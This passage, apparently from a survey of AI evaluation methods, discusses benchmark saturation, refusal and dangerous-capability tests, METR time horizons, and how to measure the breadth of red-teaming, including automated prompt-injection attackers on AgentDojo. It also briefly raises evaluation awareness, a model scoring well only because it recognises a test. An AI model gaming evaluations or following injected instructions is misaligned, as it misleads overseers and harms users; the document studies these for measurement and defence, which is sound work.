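Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly because developers often report them or other researchers often cite them. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the top category. This is a fair description of how crowded the top of many leaderboards is, but the count of 29 is fragile. The researchers recalculated the index with other settings and compared the results:

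| Change of setting | Rank correlation | Benchmarks keeping their label |
|---|---|---|
| Three top models instead of five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| α = 0 instead of 0.5 | 0.88 | 23.3% |
| α = 1 instead of 0.5 | 0.92 | 18.3% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, so the index is a reasonable way to tell which of two benchmarks is more saturated. However, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep their label with α = 1, though most of the others move to a neighboring one.

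Age seems to matter, but less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and test set size had the most consistent effects. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. If the scores stay at 0.92 and 0.90, the index is 0.98 for a test with 100 questions and 0.46 for one with 100,000. More questions do help separate models, but the regression would show a link between size and the index even if large and small tests had the same gaps between scores.

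Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cite BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, as examples that stayed unsaturated for a long time. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated but also older, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The most surprising result is that private test sets, which developers can't see or train on, were no less saturated than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't protect a benchmark, but only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to support much of a conclusion either way. Even a result with none of the four saturated would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The advice not to rely only on secrecy is sensible, but this comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

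Many published comparisons give readers no way to check for saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation research, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When saturation is good news

A test that every model passes may have served its purpose, though researchers often describe saturation as a kind of decay. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined task, scores near the ceiling mean that models have mastered the task. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise say that ties among top models weaken the case for ranking them but don't prove the benchmark invalid.

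This view is right about many tests, and it matters for safety because developers want some scores to reach the ceiling. For example, every medical chatbot should pass a test of whether it recommends lethal doses, even if the test can then no longer rank models. A saturated test also remains useful for detecting regressions. If every recent model has scored 99% and the next one scores 94%, something has gone wrong in training, and a test with a wide spread of scores might not have shown the problem as clearly.

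Models that tie at 99% may have mastered the task or may only be able to answer the questions in the test. The score is the same in both cases, so evidence of mastery has to come from elsewhere. How much this matters depends on whether a high score is meant to be reassuring or alarming.

### Refusal tests near 100%

On a test of harmful requests, a high refusal rate is meant to reassure. There are at least three ways for a model to get one, and they predict different results on follow-up tests:

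| Why the score is high | Same requests in a new format | Subtler requests in the old format |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves safely | Stays high | Stays high |
| The test is easy | Stays high | Falls |
| Training taught the model this format | Falls | May stay high |

Evaluation awareness could also produce the pattern in the last row, if the new format no longer looks like a test. None of these follow-ups would detect a model that refuses everything.

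Translation is one simple way to change the format. In Gaikwad's experiment, it was enough to lower the score from perfect in English to imperfect in five other languages.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports changes in the model's behavior that the company's standard tests did not show. On those tests, which cover harmful requests, user wellbeing and bias, the model was broadly comparable to Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. In agentic coding and computer-use tests, run without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so the low refusal rate may partly reflect a deliberate trade-off.

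Near the ceiling, it also helps to count failures instead of successes. Suppose one model refuses 99.8% of 1,000 harmful requests and another refuses 99.0%. The scores differ by only 0.8 percentage points, but the first model failed 2 times and the second failed 10 times. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time, and if the difference is real, the second model is five times as likely to answer a harmful request. If these are the best and fifth-best scores, the saturation index is 0.84, or "high". The index measures whether a test can still rank the best models, and a test that does this badly can still reveal a difference in risk.

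### Dangerous-capability tests at the ceiling

When testing for dangerous capabilities, evaluators usually can't test the dangerous act directly, so they test something easier that the act requires. For example, a model that can't troubleshoot an ordinary laboratory protocol can't guide someone through making a weapon. A low score rules out the danger if the model was trying, but a high score doesn't show that the danger is present, because the test is easier than the act.

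This means that a test loses its value as models in general improve, even if none of them becomes dangerous. Suppose evaluators initially see a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass their test 99% of the time. What they learn depends on how many models *without* the ability pass:

| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
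|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

In the last row, a pass barely changes the estimate. A fail would still be fairly reassuring, but almost no model fails anymore. When a model passes, the developer can't rule the ability out but also hasn't shown that the model has it.

Anthropic faced this situation with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, on a test of how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The company tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had reduced safety training, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. The variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, a threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic's system card adds that the test "appears saturated" and measures performance in simulation.

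The score may understate the model's ability, because a saturated test can't show how far above the range a model is. It may also overstate that ability, because real people may be harder to influence than simulated ones. Three weeks later, the card for Opus 5.5 described that model's helpful-only variant as slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the influence-campaign evaluation. This comparison deserves little weight, because a saturated test measures small differences near the ceiling badly.

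For biological weapons, Anthropic's argument now depends on specific failures rather than a low overall score. Its CB-1 category covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. The company treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because the model did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The argument also depends on the judgment that those weaknesses would stop a model from replacing scarce human experts.

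The evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.2, includes exercises in which people with expert knowledge had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card:

- Of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said that they could not have completed the task in time without the model. In a scenario about rare earths, 14 of 16 said so.
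- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

This exercise is far from saturated, since the feasibility score was only 3 out of 10 and the estimated time saved has no upper limit. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hasn't said what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it, but he doubts that this method will give advance notice of the model that does. An unsaturated evaluation is not enough on its own, because without a stated threshold, a developer could watch the numbers rise from one model to the next and never have to conclude that a model had crossed it.

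For automated AI research, Anthropic reports in its card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. The pace of development has no ceiling and is much closer to the actual concern than any test score, but it is hard to estimate. According to Mowshowitz, METR put the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes the threshold of a doubling, and Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. This better measure has moved the disagreement from what a test shows to how to interpret an uncertain estimate, which is progress but doesn't settle the matter.

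### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement was designed to avoid a fixed percentage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. To find it, METR runs a model on more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

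chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is one half.

A score measured in hours can still saturate, because the tasks in a suite only go up to a certain length. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and a model succeeds on 90% of them, its horizon must be longer than any task it attempted. The formula gives 144 hours if *b* is 1 and 48 hours if *b* is 2. The suite contains no tasks of either length, so the estimate comes from the shape of the curve.

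In January 2026, METR put the usual error in its time-horizon estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for models such as Claude Opus 4.5, because its task suite was beginning to saturate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the suite as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and gives the estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower limit is less than half the estimate, while the upper limit is more than five times as high. The suite could still show that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of at least several hours, but it provided very little information about the upper limit, which matters most for safety.

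Choices in the analysis also affect the results more when few hard tasks remain. In March, METR reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

Even a suite with enough long tasks would leave open how well human time measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

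The human times are uncertain as well. METR treats the average time of people who succeeded as exactly known, and uses a rough estimate for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The *doubling time*, which is how long horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because most errors of this kind shift the horizons of old and new models alike. That would not hold if the people METR recruited for the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

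The horizon also covers only the kinds of tasks in the suite. METR notes that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, are 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its five-hour software horizon would correspond to 3 to 8 minutes of visual computer use. A time horizon is therefore good evidence of a trend in software work, weaker evidence of how capable a particular recent model is, and poor evidence about other kinds of work.

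### What replaced the saturated tasks

In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but couldn't get one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success.

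By September, METR depended more on what the developer told it. It based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this primarily on one test, along with a questionnaire and another interview.

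That test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A contestant can always try to be faster, so the score has no obvious ceiling and is well suited to showing that one model is better than another. But a single task covers much less than 38 tasks do, and speeding up a small, well-studied training program may not resemble the rest of AI research. The other evidence came from Anthropic, whose model METR was assessing, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Outsiders are right to treat such an assessment as informed judgment, and they can independently check less of it than they could of a score on METR's own tasks.

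METR has since built harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and others that require judgment. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

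### How long headroom lasts

New tests may not keep their headroom for long. When FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, came out in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of about 25% for its model o3, a gain of roughly 23 of the 98 available percentage points in less than two months.

Forecasts of time horizons can become outdated within weeks. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15 hours. By March 5, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. A dangerous-capability test designed to last two years based on a forecast like this could become unable to rule out dangerous capabilities within a few months.

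Tests of mathematics and software may saturate unusually quickly, because developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Newsroom America reports that this kind of training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so tests of judgment could take longer to saturate. Tests of judgment also depend on human graders, who are slow and may disagree.

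A test that is too hard also limits what evaluators can learn. As long as every model's evaluation designs are useless to METR's staff, the task can show that models lack the skill, which is what a safety evaluator wants to know, but not which model is closest to acquiring it, or how close. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues reaches its highest value, 1, even when the five best models all score zero.

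## How much of the space of attacks a red team has searched

A red team isn't limited to a fixed list of questions, so it can make its test harder as models improve, but it can also repeat one attack that works. The usual metric, the *attack success rate*, is the share of attempts that produce the failure the team is looking for. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate is 60%, whether the team found 60 different weaknesses or the same weakness 60 times.

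Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, measured success and breadth separately. Their automated attacker, AutoPI, tests agents with prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions). They ran it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and compared it with other automated attackers, including PIMiner and Climbing the Hill. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt works. Breadth is the number of techniques, out of 34 in a published taxonomy, that appear in a successful attack. Against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, the results were:

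| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one template | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Of these four attackers, the one with the lowest success rate found the largest number of techniques that worked. More than 99% of the successful attacks in Climbing the Hill used the same technique.

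Breadth matters because a real attacker needs only one technique that works, so leaving techniques out of a test can only make the model look safer. Even a flexible attacker can miss the best technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while one restricted to a single technique broke 64%.

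The choice of measure can also change which defense looks best. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, count a unique vulnerability for each combination of consequence, injection method and place of injection that has at least one successful test. They tried three defenses on AgentDojo. The last column applies the percentage reductions that Damianakis and Psounis give for this experiment to the original 96 vulnerabilities:

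| Defense | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 89 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 84 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 78 |

MELON barely changed the success rate but removed the most vulnerabilities.

### Measures of breadth

Researchers measure breadth in several ways:

- *Category coverage* is the share of categories in a taxonomy that have at least one successful attack.
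- *Combination coverage* is the same share for combinations of categories, such as a type of harm paired with a type of strategy.
- *Normalized entropy* measures how evenly the successes are spread over the categories.
- *Embedding distance* measures how different the attacks are as texts, without using categories.

Category coverage is the easiest metric to compute and to satisfy. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts a category as covered if any attack scores above a detection threshold for it. The paper reports full coverage of six categories from 47 confirmed vulnerabilities. Coverage would still be full if 42 of the 47 vulnerabilities belonged to one category and the other five categories had one each.

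Normalized entropy distinguishes such cases. If *p* is the share of successes in a category and *K* is the number of categories, then

normalized entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) ÷ ln *K*

Normalized entropy is 1 when successful attacks are spread equally over all categories and 0 when they all fall in one. Suppose 100 successful attacks are split 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5 over five categories. The entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 4 × 0.05 × ln 0.05), or 0.78. Dividing by ln 5 (1.61) gives a normalized entropy of 0.48.

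He and colleagues also use the *Gini–Simpson index*, the chance that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. It equals one minus the sum of the squared category shares.

| Split of 100 successes | Category coverage | Normalized entropy | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
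| 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The second split scores higher than the third on entropy, which gives more weight to rare categories, but lower on Gini–Simpson, which mainly penalizes dominance by one category. The value of *K* also matters, because setting it to the number of categories *found* instead of the number *possible* would give the third split a perfect entropy of 1.

In the *ASPIRE* experiments, which ran the same attacker with several language models, entropy showed a difference that success rates did not. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded at least as often as GPT-5.6 Luna on two benchmarks (26.5% against 25.9%, and 42.3% against 24.8%), but the entropy of the consequences it achieved was only 0.593, compared with 0.874 for Luna. If the reported entropy and Gini–Simpson values both come from one pooled count, they are consistent only with a list of five types of consequence.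 On such a list, Flash-Lite's results were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 2.6 types, and Luna's over 4.1. These calculations count each unique vulnerability once, so they don't show how often an attacker found the same one again.

### Distances between attacks

Measures based on text don't need a taxonomy. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses one minus Self-BLEU as its main measure of diversity, to match earlier work on automated red-teaming. Self-BLEU scores how much the attacks share the same short sequences of words, so one minus Self-BLEU can rise when attacks are only reworded, as well as when they contain new ideas. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings is one minus their cosine similarity.

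Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used embeddings to measure how similar a model's attacks became as it learned to write them. Training rewarded the model only for success. At each checkpoint, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Over three runs, success on the first try rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, but the attacks became more alike, as the average distance between attacks on the same request fell by 37–39% from its level before training. Coverage, if measured as the share of requests with at least one success in eight tries, still rose from 15–23% to 100%.

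Part of the fall in distance came from the attacks getting longer. Longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding, even before training, and in two of the three runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, distance fell by 28–32%. That estimate is less certain because most attacks in those two runs ended up in the longest group, which has no upper limit. The result also depends on when distance is measured, since in one run it was 66% above its starting value after two updates and then fell.

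The mix of strategies changed too. Early in training, the most common of seven strategy families accounted for 53% of successful attacks. By the end, a different family accounted for 63%, up from 14%. This is weak evidence of narrowing, because the leading family's share grew by only 10 percentage points and Tava assigned the families with the same embedding model.

### How finely the space is cut

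As with lists of risks, coverage of attacks depends on how finely the space is divided into cells. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates attacks on personal AI assistants that keep instructions and memories in files. It combines 9 categories of risk with 12 strategies, which makes 108 pairings. It also tests two settings, whether outside content can get malicious instructions into the assistant's files ("inject") and whether instructions already there lead to harm ("trigger").

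Within the first 500 successes, the attacks covered every risk and every strategy, but not every pairing:

| What counts as a cell | Covered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Strategies | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Pairings, in "trigger" | just over 95 of 108 | 88% |
| Pairings, in "inject" | just over 65 of 108 | 60% |

A finer division would lower the figures again. The researchers also distinguish five kinds of file, so the 108 pairings become 1,080 cells when divided by kind of file and by the two settings. The benchmark they built from their results covers 100 of the 108 pairings, or 93%. Only 300 of its 330 cases belong to the two settings, so it can cover at most 28% of the 1,080 cells.

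The gap between the two settings may have a simple cause. The paper's text counts 500 *successful* attacks, but its graph plots coverage against *generated* attacks, many of which fail. Over 1,500 generated attacks, 46.1% succeeded in "trigger" and 20.1% in "inject". At those rates, 500 generated attacks would include about 230 and 100 successes. If *n* successes fall at random on 108 equally likely pairings, the expected number of pairings covered is

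108 × (1 − (107 ÷ 108)^*n*)

This gives 95 pairings for 230 successes and 65 for 100, almost exactly the reported numbers. If the graph is right, the lower figure reflects fewer successes rather than a less even search. If the text is right, both searches were clustered, because 500 random successes would cover about 107 pairings.

Combination coverage can also overstate how much of the attack space has been searched. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injections along nine dimensions with two categories each, such as whether the injected text is visible to the user. Testing all 512 full combinations would be hard, so the researchers count pairs of categories from different dimensions. There are 144 such pairs, and nine existing benchmarks together cover 125 of them, or 87%. But every attack has a category in all nine dimensions, so a single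 attack covers 36 pairs, which is 25% of the pairs but only 0.2% of the full combinations.

Most of the gaps are where testing is hardest. Of the 36 pairs in which both categories are less common, 15 (42%) are untested, compared with 4 of the other 108. Adding more attacks of the same kind doesn't fill these gaps. One of the nine benchmarks contains 208,095 different attacks, but Chang and colleagues labeled them by scenario, and they all belong to four scenarios.

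### Equal numbers of successes

A red team with more successes has more chances to cover rare categories, so a comparison of coverage should use an equal number of successes from each attacker. Damianakis and Psounis draw a fixed number of successes from each attacker, count the categories, and average over many draws. Ten successes drawn from the 80–5–5–5–5 split cover 2.7 categories on average, while ten from the even split cover 4.5, although both splits have 100% coverage when all 100 successes are counted.

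They applied this to AutoPI and its rivals at 98 successes each. AutoPI's taxonomy sweep still led, but with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4, instead of 31 to 22. The ranking also depends on how many successes are drawn. With eight each, PIMiner led by 14.3 to 10.1, because its attacks tend to combine several techniques, all of which are counted. AutoPI took the lead at about 60 successes. A curve over many sample sizes is therefore more informative than a comparison at a single size.

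Counting one attack toward several categories can badly inflate coarse coverage measures. AgentDojo's own attack template, a single text with a slot for the attacker's goal, succeeded in 98 scenarios. It contains techniques from three of the taxonomy's six classes, so this one text gives 50% class coverage.

Small counts, by contrast, can make differences in coverage look larger than they are. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, each attacker broke only four to six of the scenarios it tried. AutoPI's successes covered five of the six classes, while its adaptive rivals covered one to four. The paper's abstract describes this as 25% to 400% higher coverage, and the percentages are correct but based on very few successes.

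The results for Haiku also show that coverage measured by successful attacks falls when a model gets safer. An empty category may mean that the model resisted every attempt or that the red team made few attempts, and a reader needs the number of attempts to tell which. AutoPI is allowed enough attempts to try all 132 sub-techniques in each scenario, but by default it stops at the first success, so sub-techniques late in the order get fewer attempts.

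### Checking for circularity

Damianakis and Psounis created the taxonomy that AutoPI uses to write its attacks, and they use the same taxonomy to score those attacks. A high score could therefore mean that AutoPI is good at producing attacks that fit the taxonomy, not that its attacks are unusually varied.

Their first safeguard was to classify each successful attack by its text rather than by what the attacker intended. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each text in three separate calls, without knowing which attacker had written it, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. Only 73% of the successes from the taxonomy sweep were labeled with the sub-technique that AutoPI had been asked to use, so classifying them by intention would have mislabeled the other 27%.

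The second safeguard was a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy. The researchers masked the attacker's goal in each text, computed embeddings and measured the distances. They also used the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of different texts, from 1 if all are identical to the total number if they have nothing in common. The results at 98 successes each were mixed:

| | AutoPI, taxonomy sweep | PIMiner |
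|---|---|---|
| Techniques covered | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| Vendi score, first embedding model | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Vendi score, second embedding model | 10.6–11.8 | 13.9 |

AutoPI led with both embedding models on the scenarios that the standard template does not break. The checks therefore support the claim that its attacks are varied, but not that they are clearly more varied than PIMiner's overall. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet scored all the attackers with another research group's taxonomy, which would be a stronger test. The 31 of 34 figure also counts only known techniques.

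### When success rates can be compared

Success rates are also hard to compare across papers because they can measure different things. He et al. report a success rate of 52.4% on AgentDojo, which is the share of *tests* in which the attack succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis report 42.9%, which is the share of *scenarios* broken at least once in up to 529 attempts.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and both estimates are valid. They liken comparing mismatched rates to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival. In practice, the two red teams need the same goals, the same number of allowed attempts and a judge that scores both fairly.

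The number of attempts can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% with 392 attempts at each request, while an established method scored 31% with a single final attempt. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted unmodified requests 50 times each, with settings that made the model's answers more variable, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best sophisticated method in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, though with a different judge.

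A single-attempt success rate can't replace one measured over many attempts. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the others, while a second has a 20% chance of complying with any of them on each attempt. Both have a single-attempt success rate of 20%. After 50 attempts per request, the first model will have complied at least once with 20% of the requests, and the second with close to 100%.

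Giving attackers the same number of attempts isn't always a fair comparison either. PIMiner's attempts use about 24 times as much computing time as AutoPI's, so Damianakis and Psounis compared the two at equal total compute, which allowed PIMiner 32 attempts per scenario and AutoPI up to 529. But limiting the number of attempts is more realistic if every failed attempt risks detection.

The goals have to be both comparable and harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high success rate on such requests may just show that a model answers acceptable questions.

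Using the same judge for both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. The expected success rate is

measured rate = true rate × share of successes recognized + (1 − true rate) × share of failures mistaken for successes

In the researchers' example, two models have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These numbers imply that the judge recognizes 90% of real successes for one model and 76% for the other, and mistakes 30% and 16% of failures for successes. The researchers recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. Breadth measures need the same care, because an empty category can be counted as covered if the judge wrongly accepts a single attack.

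### Precedents from software testing

Software engineers address a similar problem with *code coverage*, the share of a program that runs at least once during its tests. The rest of the program is untested, and the tests can still miss faults in the code they run.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined how well coverage predicts whether a set of tests will find faults. The correlation was moderate to high when they ignored the number of tests, but typically low to moderate when they controlled for it. It Will Never Work in Theory, a site that summarizes software research, concluded in a 2021 post that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. For the same reason, it makes sense to compare red teams at equal numbers of successful attacks.

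*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), from the same conference, is more favorable. It finds that the share of a program's statements that run is the best of several coverage measures for predicting how many artificial faults a set of tests will catch. The two findings are compatible, since the best of several predictors can still be weak.

*DeepXplore* (2017) then adapted the idea to neural networks by introducing *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. The paper presented it as a good measure of how comprehensive a set of tests is. A standard set of 10,000 test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small networks, which seemed to show how much remained untested.

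Later studies found that such measures predicted faults poorly. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main result in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined newer criteria based on how unusual a test's activations are. For two networks, one criterion correlated positively with the number of faults in only 3 of 30 configurations, and for three other networks it had no significant correlation. A second criterion did not correlate significantly with the number of faults for any network.

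*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neuron activations distinguish normal requests from attempts to get around safety training with 93.6% accuracy. Activations could therefore help detect attacks, but this result doesn't show that tests which activate more neurons find more failures.

There is also some evidence that broad searches find defects that more efficient searches miss. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that coverage-guided searches uncover fewer defects than searches that use the network's gradients to find errors directly. But retraining a network on the errors from gradient-based searches did not repair the defects that coverage-guided searches had found.

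Studies that trained language models against attacks also suggest that breadth matters. Damianakis and Psounis cite one in which adding attacks concentrated on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. In another study they cite, robustness to unfamiliar attacks improved as the training attacks covered more skills, even though the number of training examples was held fixed. That control makes the result better evidence for the value of breadth than most of the software studies provide. Damianakis and Psounis have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks to see whether its wider coverage has the same effect.

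## Estimating the failures that no test has found

A taxonomy leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of, but the record of a search gives some information about what the search missed. If a team's last hundred successful attacks all repeated earlier ones, the team has probably found most of what its methods can find, whereas if nearly all of them were new, most are probably still unfound. Statisticians have several ways to estimate how many remain.

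### No failures in *n* trials

If a model fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a model gets 1,000 harmful requests and gives no harmful answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.3%. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't show that. If users send ten million such requests, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million requests without a harmful answer.

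Test requests are often variations on a few templates, which makes the bound too low. Suppose the 1,000 requests come from 20 templates and the model treats all requests from the same template alike. The test then has only 20 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 14%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound also doubles.

The bound also holds only for the population the trials came from. The 75 safe English answers in Gaikwad's experiment give a bound of 4%, but the failure rate in the other five languages was 9.3%.

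Attackers cause a more basic problem because they don't draw requests at random. If one request in a million gets through, random testing needs about a million tries to find it. An attacker who learns from partial successes may need far fewer, and can then keep sending the request that worked, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%.

### Kinds of failure seen only once

Most red teams find failures, so it is useful to estimate how many kinds they missed. Suppose a team has 200 successful attacks of 30 kinds. Twelve of the kinds appear once and six appear twice.

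The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is the share of successes whose kind appears only once, here 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. If the successes came in random order, each was equally likely to be the last, so there was about a 6% chance that the last one was among those 12 and therefore of a kind not seen in the first 199.

The *Chao1* estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, concerns the number of missing kinds instead:

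missing kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

If every kind were equally common, the two sides would be about equal. When some kinds are rarer than others, more of them stay hidden than the formula gives, so Chao1 is a lower bound. For the same 200 successes, the two methods give very different coverage figures:

| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next success is a new kind | 12 ÷ 200 | 6% |
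| Coverage by frequency | 1 − 6% | 94% |
| Kinds still missing | 12² ÷ (2 × 6) | at least 12 |
| Total number of kinds | 30 + 12 | at least 42 |
| Coverage by kinds | 30 ÷ 42 | at most 71% |

The 94% is the better guide to how soon the same search will find something new. The 71% is more relevant to a developer who needs to fix every kind of failure, but it is less stable. If only three kinds had appeared twice, the estimated total would be 54 instead of 42.

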